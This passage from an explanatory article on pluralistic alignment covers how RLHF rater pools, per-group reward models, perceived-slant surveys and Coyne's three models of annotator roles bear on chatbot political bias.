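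Meta used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. They signed up through a data-labeling platform, so self-selection could still affect who is in each demographic group.

### Separate reward models

A developer can also train a reward model for each group instead of one for everyone. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on all the data, which mostly learns the majority's preferences, then trains a copy further on each minority's ratings. A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot to raise whichever group's reward is lowest. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their alternative, which also learns from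 what the groups' ratings have in common, raised win rates by up to 20%.

It is hard to tell which group has the lowest reward, because Bradley–Terry scores measure only the gap between answers. If 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer X to Y, X scores 2.2 points higher than Y for A and 1.4 points lower for B. If the developer sets Y's score to zero for both groups, X gives B a score of −1.4, so protecting the worst-off group means choosing Y. If the developer instead sets X's score to zero, which the ratings equally allow, Y gives A a score of −2.2, and the same rule chooses X.

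*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that groups may be unstable or ambiguous, and that information about who belongs to them may be proprietary. Separate reward models also don't fix self-selection within a group. If the members of group B who volunteer are unusual, its reward model will learn their unusual preferences.

### Asking people to judge slant

Raters could also judge how slanted an answer seems instead of whether they agree with it, as participants did in the Stanford study of perceived slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a proposal by Andrew Hall, one of the researchers. Companies could regularly survey small groups of users, train an AI to predict their judgments of slant, and use it to test new models.

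This should make the result less sensitive to the mix of raters, because people can recognize a slant even when they like it. Democrats in the study perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, although Republicans perceived a stronger one. The judgments still depend somewhat on who gives them. A survey of a chatbot's users would also miss people who had stopped using it because of its politics.

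When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Hall cautioned that neutrality can favor the existing order and that AI could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately enough for the proposal to work.

### What raters are for

All of these corrections assume that raters should represent someone. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether they should depends on why their judgments count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

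A company may use raters to apply its own preferences to more cases than its staff could handle. OpenAI described the role of InstructGPT's contractors this way, and it preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. If this is the aim, the pool doesn't need to resemble the public, and the company remains clearly responsible for the result. The drawback is that a few designers decide how a chatbot treats everyone else.

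Raters may instead provide evidence. A representative sample is the natural way to find out what a community finds offensive, and disagreement among raters is part of the answer. For a factual question, the company needs people who know the subject. On whether something causes harm, Coyne argues that a wide range of raters may matter more than exact proportions, because people in different situations notice different harms.

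Finally, raters may have authority, like members of a small legislature whose decisions bind the company even when its staff disagree. Their claim to it rests on being a randomly chosen or representative group, and the company has to accept their decisions. Coyne recommends separate training processes for different kinds of questions:

| Question | Why raters' judgments count | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
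| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who can apply the company's preferences |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence of community views | A representative sample |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence of fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | A representative panel |

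Mixing these roles can mislead the public. If a company recruits a representative panel but drops members who disagree with its staff, the panel only reflects the designers' views. Coyne warns that the company could still present the outcome as the public's choice and so appear less responsible for any harm.

The argument against letting a panel settle factual questions is that a wrong dosage is still unsafe if most raters approve it. Adding raters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. When most of the public is mistaken, a representative panel will reflect the mistake more accurately than a skewed one. Hall similarly thinks that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions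 of slant.

Coyne's election example is harder because it combines a fact with a decision about what the chatbot should discuss. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks whether to state it or refuse to answer is a question of democratic legitimacy. One objection is that refusing isn't neutral when the answer is known. If a panel voted for refusal because many of its members rejected the official result, the chatbot would withhold a fact from everyone who asked.
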